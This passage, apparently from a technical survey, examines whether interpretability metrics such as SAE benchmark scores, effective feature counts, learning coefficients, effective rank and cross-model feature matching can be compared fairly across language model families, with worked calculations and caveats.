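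Only 7 of 34 metrics passed. Four are basic statistics, such as reconstruction error and the share of latents that ever activate. The other three are two versions of sae-probes and one of RAVEL's scores. For sparse probing with one latent, the variant accounted for 5% of the variance and the training seed for 71%.

Retraining an SAE on the same model can therefore change its score more than changing the design does. Repeated runs of the metric don't reveal this, because they use a single trained SAE. A researcher who trains one SAE per family can't separate this noise from a difference between the families. However, the four variants were deliberately similar. When Chanin compared four SAEs that differed much more in design and sparsity, the metrics agreed moderately well on which were better, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, versus 0.08 for the similar variants.

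TPP and SCR scores also often fell as SAEs trained for longer. When Chanin switched off 50 or more latents, both scores fell during training for all four of the very different SAEs. TPP rose when he switched off 10 or fewer, but SCR still fell for two of the four at its standard setting of 10. Published SAEs often differ in how much training data they had, so a model family could score higher on these two metrics because its SAEs had less training.

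### A dictionary with known features

To test whether metrics measure the right thing, which repeatability and separation can't show, Chanin used artificial hidden states made from 16,384 known feature directions. Some features are common and others rare. About two thirds of all the features form hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only if its more general parent is active. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each on these data, using five designs and seven sparsity levels.

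He could then grade the SAEs directly in two ways. The first grade was the average cosine similarity between the directions of SAE latents and the true features they were paired with. The second was how well each latent's activity matched that of its closest feature. He counted a metric as valid if its ranking of the SAEs agreed with either grade.

The table shows rank correlations with the direction grade. The sparse probing tests cover combinations of features that the SAE has enough latents to learn. TPP and SCR use 10 and 500 latents instead of the 1 and 16 used for sparse probing.

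| Metric | Few latents | Many latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | +0.48 | +0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | +0.60 |
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing does reasonably well, but it stops distinguishing good SAEs from very good ones. When the probe used 16 latents to detect a single feature, almost every SAE scored above 99%, even though their direction grades ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. SCR does well with 10 latents but is misleading with 500. Even with 10, it ranked a perfect SAE built from the true features below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

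Chanin also changed the artificial data, for example by making features active more or less often. The correlation between SCR and the direction grade then ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Each of these tests used only five trained SAEs, so the values are rough. If they hold up, a higher SCR score indicates a better SAE in one artificial model but indicates little in another. That would be a failure of measurement invariance between models that differ only in how their features fire, and real model families differ in many more ways.

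The artificial data can't test automated interpretability, which needs real text, or RAVEL, which needs a real language model. Chanin checked those by damaging a real SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Shuffling its decoder, which holds the feature directions, left the scores on sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability unchanged, because these metrics use only the encoder, which decides which latents are active. An SAE with random weights and the same L0 still scored 0.745 on sae-probes, against 0.881 for the real one. Using 0.745 as the baseline instead of 0.5, the score expected by chance, lowers the real SAE's chance-corrected score from 0.76 to 0.53.

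### Counting effective features

The number of latents that ever activate treats a latent that appears once in a million tokens like one that is active constantly. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a count that gives less weight to rare and weak latents. They add up each latent's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives a share $p_i$. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

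$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of neurons in the layer, and the ratio $\psi$ measures how much the layer relies on superposition. A value of 2 means the layer represents twice as many effective features as it has neurons.

This is the entropy version of effective rank with latents in place of singular values, so four latents with total activations in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1 : 1 again give 3.36. In a layer with two neurons, $\psi$ would be 1.68.

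Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy networks, each of which compresses 20 input features into 5 neurons. They calculated reference values from the networks' known weights, then trained an SAE with 40 latents on each network's activations and calculated the measure from that. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.94, which is good for a tool without access to the true features. But a correlation stays the same if every value doubles or rises by a constant, so this result shows that the measure orders these networks well, not that its absolute values are right. The networks were also all tiny and of one design.

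The number of effective features measured with an SAE can depend heavily on how the researcher trains it. Bereska and colleagues trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on a simple logic task, then fitted SAEs with dictionaries from half to 16 times that width. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or more, the number of effective features levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept growing because the SAE kept splitting single features into finer pieces. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features entirely. They conclude that absolute counts depend on the SAE, but that comparisons between networks are valid if the SAE configuration is identical.

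It isn't clear what an identical configuration would be for two model families. A dictionary of 32,768 latents is 64 times the width of a model with 512 dimensions but 8 times the width of one with 4,096. The effect of a given penalty also depends on the scale of the hidden states, though SAEBench's training code reduces this problem by first scaling them to a standard average size. A researcher could then train SAEs with several dictionary sizes and penalties for each family, and use the effective-feature count only where it has levelled off in both.

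Bereska and colleagues also applied the measure to a real language model, Pythia-70M. In the second of its MLP blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately), about 21,000 SAE latents were active at least once. The text of the paper gives 5,600 effective features for this block, while a figure caption gives 10,000, or twenty times the number of neurons. Both figures are less than half the number of active latents, but the discrepancy between them matters when comparing this model with others.

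A higher count doesn't reliably mean a better network. Training image classifiers to resist adversarial inputs (images altered to fool the classifier) raised the count in wide networks and on easy tasks, but lowered it in narrow networks and on hard ones. On the logic task, dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, cut the count by up to half and lowered accuracy. In a small network learning modular addition, the count correlated at 0.91 with the local learning coefficient during training. That correlation comes from one task, where both measures fell as the network moved from memorising answers to a general method, so it gives little reason to substitute one for the other in language models.

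### Calibrating the learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) has an advantage over SAE metrics because theory gives its exact value for some networks. The LLC is the exponent that describes how fast the volume of weights with nearly the same loss as a solution shrinks around it as the loss tolerance tightens. The most useful networks with known values are deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of weight matrices with no non-linear step in between. Miki Aoyagi derived a formula that gives their learning coefficient from the layer widths and the rank of the function they compute.

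The smallest deep linear network has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and computes $abx$. If the right answer is $3x$, every pair with $ab = 3$ is a perfect solution. The loss stays the same along this curve and rises off it, so only one of the two directions contributes to the LLC. The LLC is therefore 1/2, while half the number of weights is 1. Larger deep linear networks have the same kind of redundancy with millions of weights, so they are a demanding test of whether the estimator accounts for flat directions. Furman and Lau ran this test on networks with up to 100 million parameters and found that the estimates were accurate.

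Getting accurate estimates requires careful settings, above all for the size $\epsilon$ of the estimator's random steps. Its effect is easy to calculate for a single weight in a bowl-shaped minimum. Let $h$ be the steepness of the bowl in the distribution that the sampler draws from, and ignore the term that pulls the weights back to the solution. Each step moves the weight by $-\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}hw$ plus random noise with variance $\epsilon$. Once the process settles, the weight's contribution to the estimated LLC is

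$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\epsilon h/4},$$

whereas the right answer is 1/2. The table shows what the estimator gives at different values of $\epsilon h$.

| $\epsilon h$ | After 500 steps | Once settled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 or more | grows without limit | never settles |

If the step size is too small, the weight hasn't moved far enough after 500 steps and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the estimate is too high or diverges. A real network has both steep and shallow directions, so the researcher has to find a step size that works for the steepest and then run the sampler long enough for the shallow ones.

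The settings can't carry over from one model size to another, because the random noise in one step moves a network with $d$ weights by a distance of about $\sqrt{\epsilon d}$. With $\epsilon = 10^{-7}$, that is 0.3 for a million weights and 3.2 for 100 million. The larger network can leave the neighbourhood of its solution within a few steps, and the estimate then no longer describes that solution. Keeping the distance the same would require a step size 100 times smaller, and therefore more steps to explore the shallow directions. The strength of the pull towards the solution may also need to change.

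If a researcher compares two families using the same sampler setting, part of the difference in LLC may come from how well the setting suits each model. Tuning each model separately removes that problem but leaves the researcher more choices that could affect the result. A reasonable safeguard is to fix the tuning rule in advance, report the estimate over a range of step sizes, and accept it only where it stays flat. The researcher can also run the same procedure on a deep linear network with about as many weights, whose exact LLC is known. Passing this test shows that the sampler can handle that many weights, but not that it can handle attention layers or a language model whose training stopped before it reached a minimum. There are no exact values to check against in those cases.

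## Experiments that vary size or training recipe within one design

Released model families differ in size, data, batch size and architecture, so a gap between Pythia and Qwen3 on an internal metric could come from any of these. To separate the causes, researchers train a controlled suite of models that share one design, changing one setting at a time.

A suite of models that share one design is better at ruling out comparisons between families than at supporting them. If a larger batch size raises a metric but leaves capability unchanged, two families trained with different batch sizes can differ on the metric for that reason alone, and a forecaster who doesn't know the batch sizes can't correct for it. Even if the metric tracks capability in every model of the suite, a family with another design could have a different baseline or slope, and only a test on a held-out family can rule that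 out.

### SAE error as a function of dictionary size and sparsity

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and on a series of models of increasing size that share GPT-4's architecture and training set-up, including GPT-4 itself. Their SAEs keep the $k$ most active latents for each token and set the rest to zero, so the researcher fixes L0 directly instead of adjusting a penalty. They measured error as the SAE's squared error divided by the squared error from always predicting the average hidden state, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting the average.

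They trained the SAEs until the error stopped falling and fitted this law for a dictionary of $n$ latents:

$$L(n,k) = \exp(\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n) + \exp(\zeta + \eta \ln k)$$

In the GPT-4 fit, the first exponential has the constant $\alpha = -0.50$ and the coefficients $\beta_k = 0.26$, $\beta_n = -0.017$ and $\gamma = -0.042$, and the second has $\zeta = -1.32$ and $\eta = -0.085$. The second exponential doesn't contain $n$, so it sets a floor that a larger dictionary can't lower. Extra latents reduce only the first, which at fixed $k$ is proportional to $n^{\beta_n + \gamma \ln k}$. Because $\gamma$ is negative, extra latents help more when more of them can be active.

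Take a dictionary of 131,072 latents with 32 active. The logarithms are $\ln n = 11.78$ and $\ln k = 3.47$, so the first exponential is

$$\exp(-0.50 + 0.901 - 0.200 - 1.715) = \exp(-1.514) = 0.220.$$

The floor is $\exp(-1.32 - 0.295) = 0.199$. The predicted error is therefore about 0.42, and nearly half of it is floor. The same calculation gives the other values here:

| | 32 active latents | 128 active latents |
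|---|---|---|
| 131,072 latents | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 latents | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Floor | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Quadrupling the number of active latents, $k$, lowers reconstruction error more than making the dictionary eight times larger. Gao and colleagues restrict their scaling law to small $k$ because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the model's width.

Differences in sparsity can reverse a comparison between models. *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) compares three existing SAEs, for Pythia-70M, GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, and reports lower error for the larger models. The paper attributes this to sparsity, since the latents of the Gemma SAE were active more than 100 times as often as those of the Pythia SAE. Someone who compared published SAEs without checking L0 could conclude that larger models are easier to reconstruct.

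### Larger models need larger dictionaries

Gao and colleagues found the opposite within the GPT-4 series. With $k$ held at 32, a larger subject model (the model whose hidden states the SAE reconstructs) needed more latents to reach the same error. Larger subject models also had a worse exponent on $n$, the number of latents, so each doubling of $n$ removed a smaller share of the error. Since these models share an architecture and a training set-up, size is the likely cause.

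If a researcher trains an SAE with 32,768 latents on every model, error will tend to rise with model size, even with careful training. Bereska and colleagues advise keeping the SAE configuration identical, which is sound for networks of one size but introduces a size effect when the networks differ in size. A forecaster who pooled these errors would partly be fitting model size.

Training budgets can add to the effect. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge grows with dictionary size $n$ as about $n^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ on GPT-4. At the GPT-4 rate, a dictionary eight times larger needs nearly four times as many tokens. If a researcher gives the larger model a larger dictionary but the same token budget, the larger SAE finishes training further from the lowest error it could reach.

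The choice of layer also matters. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues fitted their law at a single layer, five sixths of the way through the model, and left open how it changes from layer to layer. In Gao and colleagues' own check on GPT-2 small, error rose through most of the network and then dropped in the last two layers, so a law fitted at one layer may not hold at others.

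### Ways to normalise the error

The simplest fix is to set the dictionary to a fixed multiple of the model's width. This gives larger models more latents, but it may not give them enough. Suppose, as an invented example with no error floor, that error falls with the number of latents $n$ as $n^{-0.20}$ for a small model and $n^{-0.15}$ for a large one. With 32,768 latents each, the errors are 0.125 and 0.21. If the large model is four times as wide, a fixed ratio gives it 131,072 latents and an error of 0.17, which removes about half of the gap. It would need about a million latents, 32 times as many as the small model, to close the gap completely. The required multiple also grows with dictionary size. If the small model's SAE had a million latents, the large model would need about 100 times as many.

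The point where extra latents stop helping also seems to vary between models, which is evidence against a universal ratio of dictionary size to width. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), the trade-off between sparsity and the model's loss improved until the dictionary was roughly 60 times the width. In a preliminary check on a tiny model trained on simple stories, a ratio of 5 already gave a good trade-off.

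Changing the dictionary size also affects other SAE metrics, improving some and worsening others. When Karvonen and colleagues went from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption occurs when a general latent, such as one for words starting with S, fails to activate on "snake" because a more specific latent activates instead. A researcher who enlarges the dictionary to make reconstruction comparisons fair across model sizes may therefore make absorption comparisons less fair.

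Another option is to compare the fitted exponents, which describe how quickly error falls as the dictionary grows and so don't depend on one choice of dictionary size. As a baseline, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on 768-dimensional random noise and found an exponent of −0.04. GPT-2 small, whose hidden states have the same width, gave about −0.26, since structured hidden states are easier to compress with a dictionary than noise is. At the same sparsity, the joint law for GPT-4 gives −0.16, which agrees with the finding that larger models have worse exponents, though the two fits may not treat the error floor the same way.

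The fitted exponent depends heavily on whether the fit includes the floor. In the worked example with 32 active latents, the error above the floor falls with an exponent of −0.16 between 131,072 and 1,048,576 latents. A plain power law fitted to the total errors at those sizes, 0.42 and 0.36, would give an exponent of −0.08, so two groups could study the same SAEs and report exponents that differ by a factor of two.

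Comparing the floors raises the same difficulty. An SAE with enough latents could reproduce its training data perfectly, so Gao and colleagues initially expected no floor. They added one because it greatly improved the fit, and they suspect that hidden states contain some components with little structure, perhaps even pure noise. According to *The Geometric Wall*, the floor appeared when they covered a wider range of dictionary sizes. A fitted floor is therefore an extrapolation, and a researcher who trains only small SAEs on one family may miss a floor that another group finds in a different family by training larger ones.

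Exponents also vary with the data. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) used an OpenAI model that turns a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs separately on the vectors for 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 computer-science abstracts. Error fell as a power of dictionary size, with exponents between −0.12 and −0.18. The exponents were steeper with more active latents, and slightly steeper for computer science than for astronomy. Both collections went through the same network, so the difference between fields came from the texts or from the sizes of the collections. To compare exponents for hidden states across families, a researcher would have to use the same text for each family, and even then one family may have been trained on more text of that kind.

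The last option is to replace reconstruction error with a measure of the language model's predictions, such as loss recovered. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a correlation of only about 0.8 between the two kinds of measure for SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, so the two aren't interchangeable.

Loss recovered usually measures how much of the damage to a model's predictions from setting its hidden states to zero is avoided by using the SAE's reconstructions instead. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, scores 98.2%. They think this scale is misleading, because setting hidden states to zero does so much harm that even a poor SAE scores well. They instead estimated that a language model would need 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute to predict text as well as GPT-4 does with the SAE in place.

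Equivalent compute is the most meaningful of these units, but it also depends on the model family, because loss falls with compute at different rates in different families. If loss falls as compute to the power −0.05 in family A and −0.08 in family B, and an SAE raises the loss by 5% in both, the resulting loss equals that of a model trained with 38% of the original compute in A and 54% in B. Calculating equivalent compute also requires the loss and training compute of several model sizes in the family, which not every developer publishes.

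To compare models of different sizes, it seems best to fix L0, train SAEs of several dictionary sizes on each model with enough tokens for each, and report the whole curve of error against dictionary size. This requires many SAEs per model, and repeated training runs because SAE scores vary so much between seeds. Even then, the curve measures how hard a model's activations are to reconstruct, and no controlled experiment here shows that this tracks capability once model size is known.

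### Effective rank in 108 small models

Effective rank is computed from a single network, so a suite of models can show more directly how the training recipe affects it. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 models in the style of OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. They studied the unembedding matrix, which converts the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Earlier work on Pythia had linked a low effective rank in this matrix to poor performance.

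They used the entropy of the singular values, the variant most sensitive to weak directions, and divided it by the largest value possible, which is the model's width. All the models had 6 layers and trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. The six sizes had 4, 8, 16, 28, 40 and 75 million parameters outside the token embeddings, with widths from 64 to 768. At each size, Kulkarni and colleagues varied five settings, one at a time except where noted below:

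| Setting | Values | Effective rank | Loss on Pile text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size (texts per training step) | 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 | rises with batch size | falls, then rises again |
| Weight decay (a pull of all weights towards zero) | 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 | rises with stronger decay | weak decay is best for the smallest models, somewhat stronger decay for larger ones |
| Learning rate | multiples of a recommended rate for each size | barely changes | changes strongly, and differently for small and large models |
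| Final learning rate, as a share of the peak | 0, 1%, 10% | highest at 10% | worst at 10% |
| Training tokens | 8, 32, 64, 128 billion | rises with more tokens | falls with more tokens |

Weight decay and the final learning rate are the clearest examples of settings that can raise effective rank without improving the model. A higher final learning rate raised the rank but made the loss worse.

The batch-size result probably comes from the difference in the number of training steps. Training on 8 billion tokens in texts of 2,048 tokens takes about 122,000 steps with a batch size of 32, but about 7,600 with a batch size of 512. Many of the weak models with high rank had trained on few tokens in large batches. Kulkarni and colleagues note that a matrix can stay high in rank but carry little information, much like a randomly initialised one. So a high rank can mean either that a model has learned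 a lot or that it has changed little since its random initialisation.

The token sweep doesn't isolate the effect of data, either. To keep the number of steps constant, they raised the batch size from 32 to 512 as the tokens went from 8 to 128 billion, and larger batches raise the rank by themselves. The table of settings also lists the same baseline recipe in all five sweeps, so the suite has 14 distinct recipes per size instead of 18, unless they repeated the baseline.

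Models with almost the same loss had very different ranks. Among the models with 28 million parameters, those with a loss near 5 had ranks from 40% to 80% of the maximum, or about 150 to 310 directions at their width of 384. Among the models with 4 million parameters, those with a loss around 6.5 had ranks from 10% to 80%. A forecast of a model's loss based only on a rank of 60% would therefore have a very wide range.

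Over the whole suite, though, the correlation looks strong, and a survey of released models would have found it. Kulkarni and colleagues computed rank correlations with the loss, both raw and after adjusting for other factors. They did the same for the effective rank of the final hidden states, measured at the last token:

| Correlation with loss on Pile text | Unembedding matrix | Final hidden states |
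|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | −0.699 | +0.773 |
| After removing a linear effect of size and tokens | −0.209 | −0.008 |
| After removing a standard scaling law in size and tokens | −0.724 | +0.729 |
| Holding all training settings constant | −0.130 | −0.122 |

Lower loss is better, so a negative correlation means that better models tend to have higher rank. Before adjustment, better models tend to have higher rank in the unembedding matrix and lower rank in the hidden states. A forecaster who used "effective rank" without specifying where it was measured could get the sign of the correlation wrong.

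The relationship almost disappears when all the training settings are held constant. Another table in the paper gives −0.261 for the unembedding matrix, apparently for the same quantity, but this is still far weaker than −0.699. Adding the rank to a model that already predicted loss from size, compute and tokens did not make its predictions better.

The two adjustments for size and tokens give very different results. The correlation stays strong after the scaling-law adjustment, which Kulkarni and colleagues take as a sign that rank captures something that size and tokens miss. But the linear adjustment removed most of the correlation, so it seems at least as likely that the scaling law fitted these models poorly and left some of the size effect behind.

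The results by size give some support for effective rank. With the other settings held constant, the correlation was 0.02 for the 4-million-parameter models and −0.48 for the 75-million-parameter models, the only size where it was statistically significant. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that the small models were more often trained with batches too large for them, which weakens the relation. If the trend continues, rank might be informative in models large enough to be useful. But each correlation is based on at most 18 models, and Kulkarni and colleagues warn against strong conclusions.

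Effective rank was better than loss on the Pile at predicting how much a model would degrade under quantization, which reduces the numerical precision of the weights so that the model takes fewer resources to run. Models with very low rank degraded the most, especially at the smallest size. Loss on the Pile was the better predictor of loss on a different kind of text.

Kulkarni and colleagues also tested tying, which means using the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to score output tokens. Tying raised the unembedding matrix's effective rank from 74% to 81% of its maximum in the 28-million-parameter model and from 85% to 88% in the 75-million-parameter one. The loss rose by 0.03 in the smaller model and fell by 0.03 in the larger. Training on a different web corpus, C4, changed the rank by less than two percentage points. Without tying, the rank was 49%, 74% and 85% of the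 maximum at widths of 64, 384 and 768, so dividing by width doesn't remove the effect of size here either.

### Pythia-14M and OLMo-14M

Small Pythia models get worse towards the end of training, and researchers had earlier attributed this to the falling effective rank of their unembedding matrices.

To test this, Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter OLMo-style model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M, except for one architectural difference. Pythia runs attention (the step that moves information between tokens) and the feed-forward (MLP) block in parallel within each layer, while their model runs them one after the other. Pythia-14M's loss rose late in training just as its rank dropped sharply. The OLMo-style model had neither problem.

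They then trained the same model on 8 billion tokens with a batch size of 32. Its rank fell much lower, but gradually, and the loss still didn't rise. A low rank is therefore not enough to cause the decline. They suspect Pythia's side-by-side arrangement is the cause, but they haven't tested it on its own. The largest singular value of Pythia-14M's matrix was also much higher than in their models.

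A relation between rank and performance that held within Pythia failed in a close copy of it that had the same size and training data but ordered two steps in a layer differently. Released families differ by far more than this, so a forecast based on such a relation may not carry over from one family to another.

Kulkarni and colleagues advise researchers to compare geometric measures such as effective rank only between models trained under matched settings, and to use them alongside task results. Followed strictly, this advice rules out pooling across families, because no two developers match their batch size, weight decay and learning-rate schedule, and many don't publish them. The evidence is limited, since the largest model had 75 million parameters and the study covered only the final layer and the unembedding matrix. But defending pooling would still require showing that the effect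 of the recipe shrinks in larger models. The batch-size sweep gives weak evidence of this, since rank varied less in the larger models.

### Widening the feed-forward block

Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, isolated the effect of the feed-forward block's inner width. They trained Llama-style models with about 70, 130 and 250 million parameters, using eight inner widths for each, from 1 to 8 times the width of the hidden state. They measured how many directions the block's activations used, with two of the formulas from the section on mathematics. Their soft rank is the entropy formula applied to the squared singular values, and their hard rank is the participation ratio.

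Both grew roughly as a power of the inner width $D$, but at very different rates. The soft rank had exponents of 0.87, 1.07 and 0.87 in the three models, so it grew almost in proportion to width. The hard rank had exponents of 0.44, 0.60 and 0.41. Jha and Reagen conclude that widening the block mostly adds weak directions, which the entropy formula counts and the participation ratio nearly ignores. Some of their values for the 130-million-parameter model show what dividing by width does:

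| Inner width | Soft rank | Soft rank / width | Hard rank | Hard rank / width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 135 | 17.6% | 14 | 1.8% |
| 1,536 | 442 | 28.8% | 30 | 2.0% |
| 3,072 | 582 | 18.9% | 25 | 0.8% |
| 6,144 | 1,257 | 20.5% | 53 | 0.9% |

From the narrowest block to the widest, the soft rank divided by width stays at about a fifth, so dividing by width roughly corrects for it. The hard rank nearly quadruples, but it falls by half when divided by width. A researcher comparing a narrow family with a wide one by hard rank would therefore find that the wide one uses more directions but a smaller share of its width.

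The hard rank grew as $D^{0.6}$ in this model, but the exponent is too uncertain to use as a correction. Its confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 1.02, so the right correction factor for a block eight times wider could be anywhere from 1.5 to 8. For the other two models, the intervals for the hard rank's exponent include zero. In the smallest model, the hard rank was 11 at both the narrowest width and six times that width, then jumped to 48 at seven times, so most of its apparent growth comes from the two widest blocks.

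Models with the same width can have different ranks. The 130- and 250-million-parameter models have the same hidden-state width and the same eight inner widths, but at an inner width of 768 their soft ranks were 135 and 221, a difference that correcting for width alone can't remove.

The exponents also depend on where the layers normalise. Llama-style models normalise before each block. When Jha and Reagen moved the normalisation to after each block, the soft rank's exponent fell from 0.88 to 0.71 in the 70-million-parameter model and from 1.07 to 0.82 in the 130-million-parameter model. The intervals are wide enough that these shifts could partly be noise. If they are real, a width correction fitted on Llama-style models would overcorrect the soft rank of a family that normalises after each block.

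## Experiments that change the architecture and hold the data fixed

Kulkarni and colleagues' copy of Pythia-14M differed from the original only in the order of two steps within each layer, but that change removed the link between effective rank and loss. Some developers have made a much larger change by replacing attention altogether. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token and uses attention to draw on that record. A state-space model such as Mamba instead compresses the tokens it has processed into a fixed-size state, which it updates at each token. RWKV-4 and older recurrent networks such as the LSTM also carry a fixed-size state.

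Pythia, Mamba and RWKV-4 come in similar sizes, up to about 3 billion parameters. All three were trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer, so their text positions line up and differences between them can't be due to training data. But different groups trained them with their own recipes, so architecture is the main remaining difference, not the only one. Researchers can also hold the recipe fixed by training small models of each design themselves, but this limits them to toy tasks.

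### Matching features between a transformer and Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M. Both have a width of 768, but Pythia has 12 layers and Mamba has 24. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on the hidden states after every layer of each model, then ran a million tokens of web text through both. For each Pythia latent $i$, they looked for the Mamba latent whose activations rose and fell most closely with it:

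$$\rho_i = \max_j \operatorname{corr}(v_i, v_j)$$

Here $v_i$ lists the activations of latent $i$ on the million tokens, and $j$ runs over the latents of all 24 Mamba layers. To see what a good score would be, they repeated the search on a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed and on a second set of SAEs trained on the original model.

| Where they looked for matches to Pythia-160M's latents | Average best correlation |
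|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 0.74 |
| Pythia-160M trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| New SAEs on the same Pythia-160M | 0.81 |

Two on-off latents would have a correlation of about 0.74 if one was active on all of the other's tokens and on nearly as many additional tokens. More than 30% of Pythia's latents had a correlation above 0.95 with a Mamba latent, while the same search on individual neurons found almost no similarity.

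Retraining the SAEs on an unchanged model lowers the average best-match score from a perfect 1 to 0.81. Retraining the model lowers it by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.02 more. Most of the mismatch therefore comes from the SAEs. The 0.02 may understate the effect of architecture, though, because the search covered about 590,000 candidates in Mamba and half as many in the second Pythia model, and searching more candidates inflates the best score.

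The average also depends on which latents an SAE learns. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each latent's complexity from the ten text samples that activated it most strongly. Latents that respond to a single token, such as an opening bracket, usually had correlations close to 1. Most of the more complex latents had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and latents with correlations below 0.2 mostly had no recognisable pattern.

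To correct for complexity, Wang and colleagues subtracted each latent's best correlation in the second Pythia model from its best correlation in Mamba. Suppose a latent for sarcasm scores 0.50 in Mamba and 0.55 in the second Pythia model. The difference is only −0.05, so the match in Mamba is low because sarcasm is hard to match in any model. The measured difference was near zero for more than 60% of latents and between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90%.

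The correction doesn't give the share of features that both architectures have, because a meaningless latent that scores 0.15 in both models also gets a difference of zero. It also doesn't remove latents that can appear without training. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs on random-weight Pythia models scored much like SAEs on trained ones, and latents for single tokens should match well between any two networks that read the same tokens. Wang and colleagues didn't include a network with random weights in their comparisons, so their results don't show how much of the 0.74 comes from the text alone.

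The matches support comparing layers by relative depth. The match for a latent in Pythia's layer $l$ was usually near Mamba's layer $2l$, and repeating the experiment with RWKV-169M gave similar results with slightly lower correlations. The pattern is less exact in the early layers, where Mamba's first seven layers tended to match Pythia's first three. A larger share of Mamba's layers therefore represents simple features, so a forecaster who averaged a latent statistic over all layers would get a different value for Mamba even if both models had the same features.

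Two architectures can also run the same algorithm in different places. When a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, transformers and Mamba models both predict "B". Transformers do this with a pair of attention heads. Wang and colleagues found that Mamba-130M relies mainly on the state at layer 17, and that it writes the information about "A" and "B" into that state one token after "B". A researcher who examined only the state update at "B" would miss this step.

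### Similar arrangements among the features that match

Two models' feature spaces can also be similar as a whole, with related features lying at similar distances from each other in both. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on pairs of transformers that share a tokenizer. The paired models differ in size and version, not architecture, but the method would also work for Mamba.

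One study paired latents by activation correlation, then compared the latents' directions with two measures that ignore rotation. SVCCA reduces each set of directions to its main axes and measures how well a linear map can line them up. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures whether pairs of latents that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. A middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B scored 0.70 on SVCCA and 0.195 on RSA, while random pairings scored almost zero on both. Groups of latents for emotions, calendar terms and other themes also matched better than chance in most cases.

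These scores describe a selected minority of latents. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, pairs with no top token in common, and cases where several latents matched the same one. This typically left 20% of the pairs, and only 7% in a comparison of two Llama 3 models. The two steps of the method can also give conflicting results. A set of pairs with an average activation correlation of 0.6 could have an SVCCA score of 0.03. A forecaster therefore can't yet look up a single number for the share of features two models have in common.

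Both studies can compare only the features their SAEs found. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE finds at best a subset of a model's features, and that the rare ones it misses may behave differently across models. The error floor in Gao and colleagues' fit for GPT-4 suggests that the missing part is large. If Mamba and Pythia differ in ability because of something the SAEs missed, feature matching won't detect it.

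### One dictionary for two models

Training separate SAEs and matching their features afterwards adds noise from both dictionaries. Lan and colleagues mention two newer tools, crosscoders and universal SAEs, that learn a single dictionary for several models.

To train a crosscoder on models A and B, a researcher runs the same text through both and stores their hidden states in pairs, $x_A$ and $x_B$, taken at the same point in the text. One encoder reads both states and produces a single list of latent activations $f$. Separate decoders then rebuild each state:

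$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(E_A x_A + E_B x_B + b), \qquad \hat{x}_A = D_A f + c_A, \qquad \hat{x}_B = D_B f + c_B$$

In the standard form, training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\lVert x_A - \hat{x}_A \rVert^2 + \lVert x_B - \hat{x}_B \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \big(\lVert d_{A,i} \rVert + \lVert d_{B,i} \rVert\big)$$

The vectors $d_{A,i}$ and $d_{B,i}$ are latent $i$'s directions in the two models. The models can have different widths because each model has its own matrices.

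Each latent now has one activation and a direction in each model, so the researcher can compare the two directions' lengths. Similar lengths mean that both models use the latent, and a length near zero in B means that only A does. Suppose both models use 20,000 latents, only A uses 6,000, and only B uses 4,000. A then has 26,000 features and B has 24,000, counted in the same unit. If the crosscoder splits a shared feature into ten finer latents, both counts rise by nine, whereas two separate SAEs might split the feature in only one model.

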